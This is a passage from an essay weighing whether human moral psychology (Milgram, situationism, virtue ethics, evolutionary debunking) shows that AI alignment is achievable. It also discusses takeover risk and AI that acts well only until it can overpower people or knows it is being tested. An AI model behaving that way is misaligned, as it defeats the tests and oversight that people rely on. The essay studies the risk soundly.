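The famous results look less extreme when expressed as correlations. Ignoring the sign, the correlation was 0.37 between hurrying and helping, and also 0.37 between the victim's closeness and obedience across Milgram's conditions. The average effect of company on helping is about 0.17. The dime experiment would score 0.85, but it is the one that other researchers could not repeat. In 1983, David Funder and Daniel Ozer calculated correlations between 0.36 and 0.42 for several classic experiments. They noted that critics of personality research had dismissed correlations of that size between traits and behaviour as too small to matter.

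A correlation of 0.37 matters in practice. If half of all people help, it corresponds to 68% helping in one situation and 32% in the other. By the same conversion, the correlation of 0.23 that Hartshorne and May found between two acts by the same child corresponds to 62% of the children who did the first act also doing the second, compared with 38% of those who didn't. So a strong feature of the situation usually predicts a single act somewhat better than one earlier act by the same person does. A long record of the person's behaviour predicts it about as well as the situation does.

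The best-supported situational influences are a present authority who gives explicit instructions, distance from the victim, and other people's example. Their effects in Milgram's laboratory were also larger than is typical of situational effects. Full obedience fell from 63% to 10% when two colleagues refused to continue, and to 2.5% when participants could choose the shock level. With 40 people in each group, differences that large are very unlikely to be due to chance. Being in a hurry probably has an effect too, but its size is uncertain because so few people were studied. The effect of passive bystanders is well established but modest, and it changes each bystander's chance of helping more than the victim's chance of being helped.

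Milgram's situations made nearly everyone act alike only at the extremes. In the version where the learner cried out from the next room, 25 men continued to the end and 15 stopped, though all of them faced much the same script. Some of that difference came from the men themselves. Laurent Bègue and colleagues (2015) gave personality questionnaires to people who had taken part months earlier in a French version staged as a television game show. Those who scored higher on agreeableness and conscientiousness, usually considered good traits, had given stronger shocks.

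## Do those experiments show that human values are not robust?

The experiments recorded what people did, often on a single occasion. Drawing conclusions about people's values from them requires a further argument, most of which philosophers have supplied. *The situationist critique of virtue ethics* (Sreenivasan, 2013) therefore distinguishes the psychologists, who make no philosophical claims, from philosophical situationists, who use the psychologists' results against theories that treat virtues as character traits. If the philosophers are right, the alignment proof is somewhat weaker, because it relies on most people having fairly stable values.

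### From conduct to character

John Doris makes the most detailed case in *Character and Consistency*, a chapter of his 2002 book. He says that people with a trait show the matching behaviour at a rate well above chance in situations that call for it. The trait is robust if this holds across a wide variety of situations, including ones that make the behaviour difficult. Easy situations are poor evidence of a trait, since chatting at a party where everyone is chatting doesn't show that someone is sociable.

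Aristotle and his modern followers expect a good person to be robustly good. Doris divides their view into consistency (people show a trait in very different situations), stability (they show it repeatedly in similar situations) and evaluative integration (good traits tend to go together). He accepts a version of stability but rejects the other two. On his account people have many "local" traits, so a child might reliably both refuse to copy from an answer key and pocket coins from a puzzle.

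Most of us find our friends fairly predictable, which seems to count against this. Doris replies that we see them in a narrow range of settings, rarely truly unfamiliar ones, and that this may explain why they seem predictable. He thinks the experiments that observed people in something like unfamiliar settings favour his explanation. In AI terms, he is claiming that people's good conduct is fitted to familiar conditions and may not survive a distribution shift.

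Gilbert Harman had drawn a stronger conclusion in *Moral Philosophy Meets Social Psychology* (1999). He argued that ordinary moral thought commits the "fundamental attribution error" of ignoring circumstances and confidently attributing behaviour to character. He wrote that there is no evidence that people have character traits in the relevant sense, and that we should teach ourselves to stop believing in them because the belief leads to much evil. Clarke, in *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits*, doubts that the error is as common in everyday judgments as in laboratory ones. Even if people do exaggerate the importance of character, character could still matter.

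Harman relied mainly on Milgram, as Joel Kupperman notes in *The Indispensability of Character* (2001), but even Milgram's subjects responded differently to nearly the same script. Doris opened *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (1998) with the experiment on finding a dime in a phone booth, which other researchers could not replicate, and his standard example of a local trait is a person who helps after finding a dime and doesn't otherwise. The schoolchildren who cheated on one test and not another are better evidence for his view, but their average conduct over many tests would have been quite predictable. Doris's claim that knowing someone's character seldom justifies a confident prediction about a single act is therefore well supported, but there is much less support for the claim that people have no general tendencies.

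### Replies in defence of character

Some defenders accept the results and say they were to be expected. Michael DePaul argues that Plato would have predicted them, because classical philosophers thought virtue was rare. Doris grants that a few people may be truly virtuous, but thinks this reply gives up much of virtue's appeal, which was the promise that ordinary people with a good upbringing could come close to being virtuous.

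An optimist about AI can give that up more easily than a moral educator can, since one robustly good person would be enough for an existence proof. But such a person is hard to identify. Suppose that 1,000 people have no lasting differences in character and each has a 50% chance of refusing an immoral order each time. After five such orders, about 31 of them would have refused every time (1,000 × 0.5⁵) and would appear robustly good. A single refusal in Milgram's experiment is even weaker evidence of robust values.

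Other critics object to the tests. Gopal Sreenivasan accepts the data in *Errors about errors* (2002) but argues that the experimental situations did not adequately test for a trait, partly because they ignored how the subjects saw what they were doing. A child who pockets a stray coin may not think of it as stealing, and one who lies to protect a classmate may think of it as loyalty. Rachana Kamtekar argues in *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character* (2004) that the experiments looked for isolated dispositions to act in stereotyped ways, whereas traditional virtue ethics is about how a person weighs everything they care about when reasoning. Batson's follow-up with hurried students, in which haste mattered mainly when someone was depending on them, fits her view.

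The reply is partly right, but it moves the weakness from people's values to their perception of the situation. Doris offers two readings of Milgram. On one, the participants still saw that the learner deserved compassion, but the pressure of the situation overrode it. On the other, the pressure stopped some of them from seeing this properly. If haste or a man in a lab coat can change how someone sees a situation, values that depend on seeing it correctly are only as robust as that perception. Doris also doubts that anyone would want to be remembered for admirable moral perceptions and average behaviour.

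Another option is to lower the standard for having a trait. Kupperman says that the idea of perfectly invariable traits is easy to refute, and that character can consist of tendencies that make some conduct more likely in certain kinds of situation. The philosopher Christian Miller goes further and argues that most people have neither virtues nor vices but mixed traits, which produce good or bad behaviour depending on what is at stake for them. For example, someone may be disposed to help when it would relieve guilt and to hold back when it might be embarrassing. These dispositions operate in many settings, so on Miller's view people behave consistently but not always well. This fits the behaviour of the clerks who were more likely to return a wallet when keeping it would have made them feel like thieves.

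Maria Merritt and Mark Alfano think stable character depends partly on other people. Merritt argued in 2000 that Aristotle was wrong to want a character that sustains itself without help, and that relationships and social settings do much to keep people's character stable. Alfano agrees with the situationists that most people lack robust traits, but recommends attributing virtues to them anyway, because people tend to live up to the description. In a 1975 experiment, schoolchildren whose teachers told them they were tidy littered less than children told they ought to be. Alfano concludes that virtue requires social reinforcement.

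For ordinary life, this is more encouraging than Harman's view, but it should worry anyone who extrapolates from people to very powerful minds. A dictator can dismiss the friends who expect better of him. If other people's expectations hold a person's values in place, those values may be least secure when the person no longer needs other people.

### Five meanings of "robust"

Doris and his critics mostly argue about conduct, while the existence proof for alignment is about values. An optimist who says that human values are robust could mean at least five things. A man in Milgram's experiment might sweat, argue with the experimenter, say he wants to stop, and still go on to 450 volts.

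| What "robust" might mean | Does he qualify? |
|---|---|
| The same behaviour in every setting | No, since he would almost certainly never have shocked a stranger on his own initiative |
| The same endorsed aims, despite lapses | Probably, if his protests were sincere |
| Good conduct on average | Perhaps, since one hour says little about the rest of his life |
| No disastrous conduct, even in the worst case | No, since for all he knew he was killing someone |
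| The same aims after a large gain in power or ability | Unknown, since he was taking orders and had less power than usual |

Almost nobody behaves the same way in every setting. Fleeson's participants, for example, were kind at one hour and curt at another. Behaving the same way everywhere would also be undesirable. A good doctor is gentle with a frightened child and firm with a patient who wants opioids, out of concern for both. So behaving differently across settings is weak evidence about a person's values.

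There is better evidence that people keep their aims even when they fail to act on them. When Milgram's experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, several participants gave weaker shocks than he had asked for and assured him that they were following instructions. They would have had little reason to do this if obeying had become what they wanted. Doris also assumes lasting aims in his own advice. He imagines someone who is invited to dinner by a colleague, after a long flirtation, while their spouse is away. Doris thinks this person should decline because they sincerely value fidelity but can't rely on themselves to act on it "once the candles are lit". Someone who plans around a weakness in this way has kept their aim despite it.

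Surveys point the same way. Taciano Milfont and colleagues (2016) followed thousands of New Zealanders for three years and found that their priorities among broad values, such as security or concern for others, were highly stable. But these are self-reports from people living ordinary lives, and a sincere aim can do little to help others. The telephone participants did better in this second respect than the man in the table, whose protests would not have made his learner any safer.

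The evidence best supports the claim that people behave well on average. The previous section's calculations showed that people's average conduct is stable over time, and in most places it is also decent. The United Nations estimated 5.8 homicides per 100,000 people in 2021. If each had a single killer, about one person in 17,000 killed somebody that year. Laws and police are part of the reason the rate is this low, so it describes people in functioning societies rather than people in general.

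But people who behave well on average can still occasionally do terrible things. Someone who acts well in 999 of every 1,000 important choices has a 63% chance of at least one failure in the next thousand (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). For example, in July 1942 a German reserve police battalion, mostly middle-aged men from Hamburg, was ordered to shoot the Jewish women, children and elderly people of Józefów in Poland. Their commander had tears in his eyes as he gave the order, and he offered to excuse any older man who did not feel up to it. According to the historian Christopher Browning, about a dozen of nearly 500 stepped forward. Others avoided shooting or gave up during the day, but Browning estimates that at least 80% of those assigned to shoot continued until they had killed about 1,500 people.

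Most of those policemen had presumably been unremarkable citizens, and the commander's tears suggest that some of his earlier values were intact. So people's values are not, in general, robust in the worst case. Some individuals' values may be, since some people hid Jews for years at the risk of their lives. But many rescuers acted only after somebody asked them to, and nobody knows how they would have responded to other kinds of pressure.

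### Values outside the conditions that formed them

The last meaning, keeping the same aims after a large gain in power or ability, is the hardest to study because so few people have had such a gain. Autocrats come closest. Most have governed badly, but they may have been unusual before they took power. If 2% of people are psychopaths and a psychopath is 100 times as likely as anyone else to seize power, then about two-thirds of autocrats would be psychopaths (2 ÷ 2.98), and their record would be weak evidence about the rest of us. But many rulers seem to get worse over the years, which is one reason countries have term limits. That could be because power changes them, though selection could also explain it if ruthless people hide their intentions until they are secure.

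Optimists have pointed out that people hardly ever pretend to be kind for 25 years and then turn on everyone once they would benefit, as pessimists fear an AI might. This would be stronger evidence if many people had been able to gain enormous power that way.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety for many years, raised a wider form of the worry in 2018. Machine-learning systems often fail on distribution shifts and on adversarial examples, which are inputs found by searching for ones the system misjudges. A tiny change to a photograph can make an image classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. Dai sees no reason why the parts of the brain that make value judgments should be immune. He came to suspect that people behave sensibly only within a small region of possible situations and badly all around it, whereas he had previously thought of human failures as something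 like software bugs that turn up in rare cases.

His examples assume that the AI is trying to help. It might give people so much power, so quickly, that their moral development could not keep up. It might invent pleasures far more compelling than today's video games and social media. A person might ask it for the best arguments about ethics and receive one that was wrong but irresistible. An AI that searches for whatever people like most is, in effect, searching for adversarial examples. Deliberate manipulation would be worse, because an attacker can easily check whether someone has adopted the new values, while a defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful discussion. People could protect themselves by refusing to listen to anybody, but then they would also stop learning.

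One researcher replied that people can reason explicitly as well as react, and that explicit reasoning has worked far outside the environment in which it evolved. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but said that both can err in the same direction. He cited Nazism and cults as cases where people had already exploited this weakness in others. The policemen at Józefów had lived under nine years of Nazi propaganda.

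Another critic asked how a person's values could be wrong by their own standard, since if they rank two alien situations in some arbitrary way, that ranking is simply what the person values. Dai had no full answer. He thinks some values are more arbitrary than others, and that a preference that comes from stretching a concept past the point where it makes sense is more like the effect of a cosmic ray on the brain than a considered belief. This is plausible, but it means people could disagree about whether someone's values had survived. In the case of contraception, for example, a critic of Turner's argued that people once wanted sex and children together, kept the part they liked, and afterwards declared it had been their true value all along.

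### The pill that changes what you want

That critic had first made a more general argument that human values look stable only because people are limited, and that if people could modify themselves and become much more intelligent, little of what they now value would remain. Turner answered with a thought experiment in which you are offered a range of pills that would each change your values, and you can understand what each would do. One would make you care only about paperclips. He asked whether you would choose a pill that left your new values almost completely opposed to your present ones. The critic conceded that he had approached the question from the wrong angle.

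Turner's point is a strong argument against the idea that minds that can change themselves will drift at random. As with the pleasure machine, people would judge the offer of the pill by their current values. But the argument applies to bad values as well as good ones. As an example of someone with integrity but no virtue, Doris mentions a Nazi whom nobody can bribe to spare Jews, and he would refuse the pill too.

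The thought experiment also depends on the taker understanding the pill and facing the whole change at once. Suppose someone takes 300 pills in a row, each of which preserves 99% of what they care about at the time and offers something attractive in return. Only about 5% of what they originally cared about would remain (0.99³⁰⁰), although no single pill looked like a betrayal. Power and persuasion, which worry Dai more, may change people without offering them a choice.

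Some real drugs do something similar. Dopamine agonists relieve the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by imitating dopamine in the brain. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) examined 3,090 patients and found that 17% of those taking these drugs had a compulsion such as gambling, shopping, binge eating or sex, compared with 7% of the others. The patients were not randomly assigned to the drugs, but the compulsions often fade when the dose is reduced. Patients had agreed to treatment for a tremor or stiffness, and few would have chosen to develop a compulsion. Most did not develop one, but the drugs are also very crude compared with what a superintelligent AI might devise or do to itself.

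The human case therefore gives good support to the claim that a trained mind can behave decently on average, and reasonable support to the claim that its aims can outlast its lapses. Both claims hold for people with roughly ordinary power, living among others who expect things of them. The evidence counts against identical behaviour in every setting, which matters little, but it also counts against trusting ordinary people in the worst case, and that is a serious problem. Nobody has tested whether human aims would survive an enormous gain in power or ability, and the partial evidence from rulers and from drugs is not reassuring.

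## What can one example prove?

Even if human values were as robust as any optimist hopes, humans would still be one example of how a general intelligence can turn out. One example can refute a rule without showing how often the rule fails. The number 2 refutes the claim that no even number is prime, but it is the only exception. Europeans once used "black swan" to mean something that could not exist, but in 1697 Dutch sailors found black swans in Australia, where they are common.

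### Two proofs with the same form

| | Misalignment proof | Alignment proof |
|---|---|---|
| The actual case | Selection favoured fitness, and people seldom pursue it | Reward trained human brains, and most people came to care about others |
| The rule it refutes | Training always instils its objective | Trained minds cannot care |
| What it leaves open | How often training fails to instil its objective | How often trained minds come to care |

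Few people believe either rule. Hardly any researcher thinks training always works, and even Yudkowsky grants that humans came to care about some things in the world. Thagard's view that caring needs human biology comes closer to the second rule, but the human case alone does not refute it, because humans have that biology. Optimists and pessimists mostly disagree about how often training works, which neither proof establishes.

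*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an online essay, accepts the weak form of the misalignment proof, that a process can select for one thing and produce a mind that wants another, but argues that evolution supports little more than that. One reason, close to Turner's point about the genome, is that evolution had an impossible task, so its failure is weak evidence that engineers, who adjust the network itself, will fail at a possible one. A reader replied that pessimists don't need evolution, because they have a general argument. Training a complicated system until it scores well does not reveal how it gets the score, so nobody can safely predict what it will do in new situations without studying it further. Evolution is then one illustration of this argument, perhaps the best known.

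### How many cases are people?

The human species evolved only once, but billions of people have each had somewhat different genes and a different childhood, so some optimists treat human lives as an enormous body of data. Sharmake Farah, who writes online as Noosphere89, took this further than most in *Arguments for optimism on AI Alignment*. He argued that innate reward systems give people goals such as empathy for their own group so reliably that the evidence could cut estimates of extinction risk by 5 to 15 orders of magnitude or more. He has since added a note to the title saying that he does not endorse this version.

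If *n* independent trials all succeed, we can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. Eight billion successes would put it below four in ten billion, a little over nine orders of magnitude below 1. Reaching 15 orders of magnitude would take three quadrillion successes in a row, but only somewhat more than 100 billion people have ever lived. The human record also contains many failures, including psychopaths.

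A more basic problem is that people are not independent trials. They nearly all have the same kind of reward system and grow up among other humans. Survey statisticians face a similar problem when they test many pupils from one school, because pupils in the same school tend to resemble one another. They correct for it with the formula

n(effective) = n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Here ρ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly outcomes within one group resemble one another compared with outcomes across groups. For one very large group, the number of independent cases is close to 1/ρ. If ρ were 0.01, eight billion people would count as about 100 independent cases. They would count as two if ρ were 0.5, and as one if it were 1. Nobody knows ρ for minds, because estimating it would require comparing several reward systems that had each produced a general intelligence.

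The number of cases therefore depends on the question. Billions of people provide evidence on whether learning reliably produces care, given a human reward system and a human upbringing, but they amount to about one case for whether a different reward system would work as well. People with unusual reward systems, as psychopaths may have, provide some further evidence, but it is discouraging. Other species, such as the voles, have different reward systems, but none has human intelligence.

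The pessimist's argument from evolution also rests on about one example. Natural selection has shaped millions of species without giving any of them an explicit desire to spread their genes, but only humans could have understood that goal.

### Working out a rate from one success

Bayesian statistics lets us calculate how much one case should change our prior belief about a rate. Let *p* be the share of reward systems that would produce a caring mind if used to train a general intelligence. Under a uniform prior, every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely before we look at any evidence.

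The chance of seeing a success is *p*, so one success weights each value of *p* in proportion to its size. The new probability density is 2*p*, and its mean is 2/3. The probability that *p* lies below *x* is *x*², which equals 5% when *x* is about 0.22. So after one success, we can be 95% confident that more than a fifth of reward systems would work. Adding one failure changes the density to 6*p*(1 − *p*), which lowers the mean to 1/2 and the lower bound to about 0.14. Someone might count psychopathy as the failure. A pessimist might count evolution instead, although that changes the question from whether a reward system produces care to whether a training process produces what it selected for.

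A lower bound of 22% from a single case looks too good to be true, and most of it does come from the prior. A prior of this family behaves like a set of imaginary earlier cases, with *a* successes and *b* failures. After *s* real successes and *f* real failures, the mean is

(a + s) / (a + b + s + f)

The uniform prior has *a* = *b* = 1, as though we had already seen one success and one failure. Other priors give very different answers for the same evidence.

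| Opinion beforehand | *a*, *b* | Mean beforehand | After one success | After one success and one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every rate is equally likely | 1, 1 | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| Most reward systems work | 9, 1 | 90% | 91% | 83% |
| Few reward systems work | 1, 99 | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Almost none work, or possibly almost all | 0.01, 0.99 | 1% | 51% | 34% |

The last two people both start at 1%. The first thinks each reward system has its own small chance of working, so the human case barely changes their estimate. The second thinks success depends on some fact common to nearly all learning minds. If that fact is favourable, almost everything works, and one success is strong evidence that it is, so the human case moves them to even odds. Christiano and Yudkowsky have a similar disagreement about whether kindness needs every cause on a long list or only one of them.

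Even the uniform prior depends on how we divide up the outcomes. If we count "caring", "indifferent" and "hostile" as three separate outcomes and treat every mixture of them as equally likely, the mean for caring starts at 1/3 and rises to only 1/2 after one success. That is 17 points lower than the estimate with two outcomes, though the evidence about humans is the same.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, Ben Garfinkel made a related point about AI risk as a whole. He calls the evolution of human intelligence and values "a single datapoint" with many important differences from AI. He argues that when a risk is this hard to analyse, people's starting estimates matter a lot, because evidence and arguments can only move them so far. He suspects that some worried people start near 50% and want evidence that would lower their estimate, while others, including him, start low and want arguments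 that would raise it.

The comparison class matters about as much as the prior. "Reward systems" could mean every mathematically possible one, most of which would probably train nothing coherent, or the ones engineers are likely to write, or only those that closely copy the human one. Optimists can reasonably expect a much higher rate in the last group than in the first, but the calculation gives 2/3 for all of them. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* illustrates the limits of broad classes with wars. Most wars cause fewer than a million casualties, which is a sensible starting point for guessing the toll of the next one, but it would be absurd to estimate the toll of a war under way from that figure and ignore reports from the front. The essay argues that AI is now like the war under way, because experiments on actual systems outweigh any analogy. If so, this weakens the alignment proof as much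 as the misalignment proof.

The calculation also assumes that humans are a random draw from the class. Suppose that only creatures who care for one another can build the language and institutions that science needs. Then, for any *p* above zero, any species able to ask the question would find care in itself. We would learn nothing about *p* from finding it, and the mean under the uniform prior would stay at 1/2.

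A footnote to *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* proposes a selection effect that favours optimism about alignment. A civilisation that aligned its AI would probably run many simulations of its own past, so people living through this period are more likely to be in a history where alignment succeeded. The argument requires accepting that we may well be simulated, and it is hard to see how anyone could check it.

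### Choosing the target afterwards

Observers called human learning a success after finding that people care. Nobody had specified care as its objective beforehand, so the example doesn't show that learning can instil a value chosen in advance. A man who paints a target around his bullet hole hasn't shown that he can shoot, for the same reason. The misalignment proof seems stronger here, because anyone who understood natural selection could have named fitness as its criterion before humans existed.

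Deciding which trait counts as a success after seeing the outcome makes a success easier to find. Suppose an observer would have counted any of 20 traits, such as courage or honesty, as a success of training, and each had a 5% chance of appearing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would appear is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Optimists can reply that evolution intended nothing either. A pessimist can avoid talk of intentions by treating selection as a scoring rule, but somebody still has to decide what the rule scores. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for assuming that it scores the number of copies of a molecule. The essay argues that if this were right, organisms would pack their cells with spare copies of their DNA, which would take few resources. But they rarely make more DNA than they need, and human red blood cells even discard their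 nuclei. The essay concludes that selection favours the spread of inherited traits. Most people want there to be future people like themselves, so by that measure they are roughly aligned.

People can also choose how much success to require. In *Evolution has succeeded at aligning homo sapiens brains to date*, a comment from the debate over his essay, Cannell says his standard is much weaker than his critic's, and he considers it "uselessly unrealistic" to require a score near the maximum possible. So pessimists also choose a standard knowing how humans turned out. The difference is one of degree, since all the candidate definitions of fitness come from the theory of selection and none depends on what people happen to admire.

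The optimists also reply that care could easily have been absent. Darwin, in *The Descent of Man*, noted that herds sometimes expel a wounded animal or gore it to death, and called this "almost the blackest fact in natural history". He thought lions and tigers feel sympathy for their own young but not for any other animal's. Alignment researchers would also have a reason to look for care however humans had turned out, because they want an AI that wants people to do well, so care is a less arbitrary target than courage would be.

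The human example would be stronger evidence if someone could have predicted care from the reward system alone. Farah suggested that an anthropologist living 100,000 years ago who understood human reward circuits would have predicted empathy for the group, parental love and revenge. A critic answered that such predictions work because these traits help people keep their influence over what happens next, and that the same reasoning gives no prediction for a mind powerful enough to keep its influence easily. If the critic is right, the anthropologist could have predicted how people treat one another in a band of foragers, but not what one of them would do with unlimited power.

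### Grading human values by human values

Darwin also imagined people reared under the same conditions as hive-bees. Unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would object. He thought any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once it became about as intelligent as a human. This view supports the optimists' hope that care is not a fluke, but he expected the content of that conscience to depend on the animal's instincts.

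A philosopher among these bee-people could cite her own species as proof that alignment works, since crude rewards had trained billions of minds and nearly all of them had learned that killing one's brothers is sacred. Almost any species that could judge its own values would approve of them, so humans' approval of their own values is almost no evidence that training went well. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that "a superior bee" would want a milder solution to the problem of surplus males. Darwin doubted it, because many human societies had dealt with their own population problems by killing baby girls.

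In an essay also published as *why we mostly don't need to worry about AI*, Farah wrote that humans came to have human values and did not simply trick their reward systems. In the discussion of the essay, a critic called this a tautology because we infer human values from what people do, so people will always turn out to follow them. If most people spent their lives stimulating their own reward circuits, we would conclude that this was what humans valued. Addiction looks like a malfunction partly because most people are not addicts.

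The critic then sorted human traits to show how little could count against the optimist.

| | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Empathy, which counts as a success | Selfishness and laziness, which count as ordinary human nature |
| Rare | Boundless compassion, which nobody expected of everyone | Psychopathy, which counts as an exception |

Only behaviour both common and terrible would count as a failure, and the critic argued that a society full of it would not last, or would come to regard it as normal. He compared the optimist to a magician who asks someone to pick a card, looks at it, and says it was the one he intended. Farah answered that he was also relying on brain research and machine learning, and that his account would fail if the reward system did not change the brain towards what it rewards.

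The critic's objection holds against the claim that humans acquired human values, but it is much weaker against the claim that humans care. Whether someone cares about another being doesn't depend on what most people do, so predictions about caring behaviour can be wrong. The public wrongly predicted what clerks would do with the lost wallets, and psychiatrists wrongly predicted what Milgram's volunteers would do. Neither result would have surprised anyone if people behaved well by definition.

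History supports the critic on the other point. Slavery was both common and terrible, and it lasted thousands of years in societies that mostly considered it normal. Only people whose standards had changed could count it as a failure. We may be overlooking a similar failure because of our own standards, and keeping billions of chickens in sheds is an obvious candidate.

Philosophers call a more general form of this worry evolutionary debunking. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain it with a thought experiment inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then you learn that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, and one species of baobab does grow wild there, but you no longer have any justification for it. Natural selection may have shaped our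 values in a similar way, since it favours values that spread genes, whether or not those values are right. Sharon Street argues that it is therefore extremely unlikely that our values match moral truths that hold independently of us.

Some versions of the argument do not undermine the kinds of care that optimists most need. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think evolutionary explanations undermine egoistic values but not impartial concern for everyone, and François Jaquet uses a debunking argument against favouring one's own species. On this reasoning, a mother's love for her baby, which Hinton proposes as a model for AI, is easy to explain away because selection clearly favoured it. Concern for distant strangers and animals is harder to explain away, but people have much less of it.

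Dale and Saad stress that debunking arguments are extremely controversial. Some philosophers reject them because the same reasoning would undermine many other beliefs. Constructivists, including Street, hold that moral facts depend on our attitudes, so there was no independent moral truth for evolution to lead us away from. For much the same reason, a society can't be mistaken about its own etiquette. But on this view, a different course of evolution would have produced different moral facts, and the simplest version seems to imply that the bee-people are right to kill their brothers. This defense of human values therefore gives up the claim that humans turned out better than the bee-people.

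An optimist can avoid most of this by claiming only that training produced minds that care, not that it produced good ones. An engineer who wants an AI to care about people has chosen that target before building anything, and can check whether the AI meets it without first proving that human values are correct. The engineer still has to decide which kind of care to aim for, because human care favours relatives and often ignores suffering.

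## Must the optimist prove more than the pessimist?

Many pessimists think that an optimist about AI has to prove much more than they do. Someone who warns that a bridge might collapse needs only a credible reason, such as a crack in a girder, but the engineer who opens it to traffic needs good evidence that it will hold. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, a 2023 reply to Pope and Belrose's essay, Soares gives the main reason for this view about AI. People can predict and simulate how an AI will behave when it first sees a real chance to overpower them, but only the real situation tests the prediction. "And unfortunately you die if you get it wrong," he writes, whereas in ordinary training engineers can correct a mistake and try again.

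### How small must the risk be?

A simple calculation makes the argument exact. Let *B* be what the world gains from building a powerful AI now, instead of waiting, if all goes well. Let *L* be the fall from that good outcome to a disaster, so that *L* includes the lost benefit. If *p* is the chance of disaster, the expected gain from proceeding is *B* − *pL*, which is positive only if

p < B / L

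Suppose everything people now have is worth 100 units, and building the AI now would add 10. A disaster that destroyed all of it would leave people 110 units worse off than success would, so proceeding makes sense only if the chance of disaster is below 10/110, or about 9%. If the disaster also destroyed a future worth 1,000 units, the difference would be 1,110 and the threshold would fall to 0.9%. Pope and Belrose's estimate of a 1% risk of extinction is well below the first threshold and slightly above the second. People who agree about the risk can therefore disagree about whether to proceed because they value future generations differently.

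With a threshold this low, a pessimist doesn't need to show that disaster is likely. A well-supported estimate of a 5% chance of disaster would be enough to stop someone who values the future this way.

### Three hundred successes

Showing that a failure rate is low takes a lot of evidence. The bound of 3/*n* applied earlier to eight billion human lives, which statisticians call the rule of three, comes from the equation (1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05, where *f* is the failure rate at which *n* trials would have only a 5% chance of all succeeding. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, or 473 trials in total if one of them fails.

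Humans would probably not pass. The lowest main estimate of psychopathy among adults in Sanz-García and colleagues' analysis was 1.2%. If that is right, a random sample of 300 adults would have less than a 3% chance of including no psychopaths. Psychopathy is only one way to fail, and few of those adults would ever have had much power over anyone.

An AI company can run far more than 300 tests, but 300 copies of one model in similar situations are not 300 independent trials. Byrnes argues in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* that an AI that keeps learning, as people do, changes as soon as it reads the morning newspaper, so earlier experiments tested a different system. Samin (2023) argues in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* that engineers who don't understand how a smart AI works could not trick it into mistaking a simulation for the real world. If he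 is right, passing many tests shows only how the AI behaves when it knows it is being tested.

Engineers can establish that a bridge is safe without testing 300 copies, because they understand steel and loads well enough to calculate. An optimist could likewise meet the burden without trials by explaining why an AI behaves well. Byrnes writes that if an aeroplane tends to pitch left in thin air, its designers can probably work out why quite soon. But if a language model always answers a certain prompt with "apple", he thinks it might take him decades to give a satisfying explanation of why it did not answer "banana".

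### The risk of waiting

The threshold can also be too strict to guide decisions. If someone values the future at a billion times the present, the loss in the example becomes about 100 billion units, and they would have to refuse any risk above one in ten billion. No experiment could show that a risk is that small. The same reasoning would rule out almost every important decision, including a decision to wait, because waiting has risks too.

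Belrose (2023) makes the case against waiting in *AI pause will likely backfire*. She argues that a pause would confine safety research to weak models and push development towards less careful laboratories. Computer chips would go on improving, so abilities might leap when the pause ended. She also fears that a world government strong enough to enforce a pause could become a permanent tyranny. If *q* is the chance that waiting leads to an equally complete disaster, the condition for proceeding becomes

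p < q + (1 − q) × B / L

In the example with the larger future, a *q* of 3% raises the threshold from 0.9% to about 3.9%. If waiting is the more dangerous choice, proceeding is better however small its benefit. Optimists and pessimists can use the same formula, but both must estimate the risk of proceeding and the risk of waiting. Belrose argues for a high *q* mostly from predictions about governments and laboratories, and those predictions need their own evidence.

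She also puts the burden of proof on those who want a pause, because governments don't pause most new technologies. But most technologies fail in ways that hurt a limited number of people, and their makers can fix the fault. Governments often shift the burden when failures would be severe or hard to notice. A company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, but needs no such approval to sell a new chair. Belrose accepts this principle. She thinks engineers can align AI because they can notice and correct mistakes, and that almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from sudden leaps in ability that would leave no time for correction. She and Soares disagree mainly about how likely such leaps are.

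### The burden follows the claim

Some pessimists claim more than that AI might go badly. In his 2026 essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes divides pessimists into two groups. The larger group puts the chance of human extinction between 5% and 50%. Byrnes belongs to a smaller group that considers even a 50% chance of survival "deliriously over-optimistic". Yudkowsky and Soares are in this group too. Their 2025 book claims that everyone will die if anyone uses anything like present methods to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

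To support that claim, they have to show that nearly every way of applying present methods would fail. One case in which natural selection failed to instil its objective can't establish this. Pope and Belrose have the same problem at the other extreme, since putting the risk of extinction at 1% means being 99% sure of survival. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%.

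The human case supports each side to a different degree, depending on how much it claims.

| Strength of the claim | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | "Training can produce a mind that cares." Strong support, although an AI might lack something that human care requires | "Training can fail to instil its objective." Strong support, since people understand genetic fitness and seldom pursue it |
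| Likely | "Powerful AIs will probably care about us." Some support, since most people care about others, but all of them had a human reward system | "They probably won't." Some support, since people often treat weaker beings badly, but evolution differs from AI training in many ways |
| Almost certain | "It is safe to proceed." Evidence against, since some adults have little concern for others and ordinary people can do terrible things under pressure | "Everyone will die." No support by itself, and slight evidence against any view that trained minds almost never care |

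Yudkowsky and Soares also don't need near-certainty to oppose building superintelligence. At a threshold of 9%, a convincing case for a 20% risk would be enough. Near-certainty matters more to a company that expects a rival to build the AI anyway. If the risk is 20% and the company thinks it would be more careful than its rival, it might decide to race, but it has no reason to if everyone dies whoever wins.

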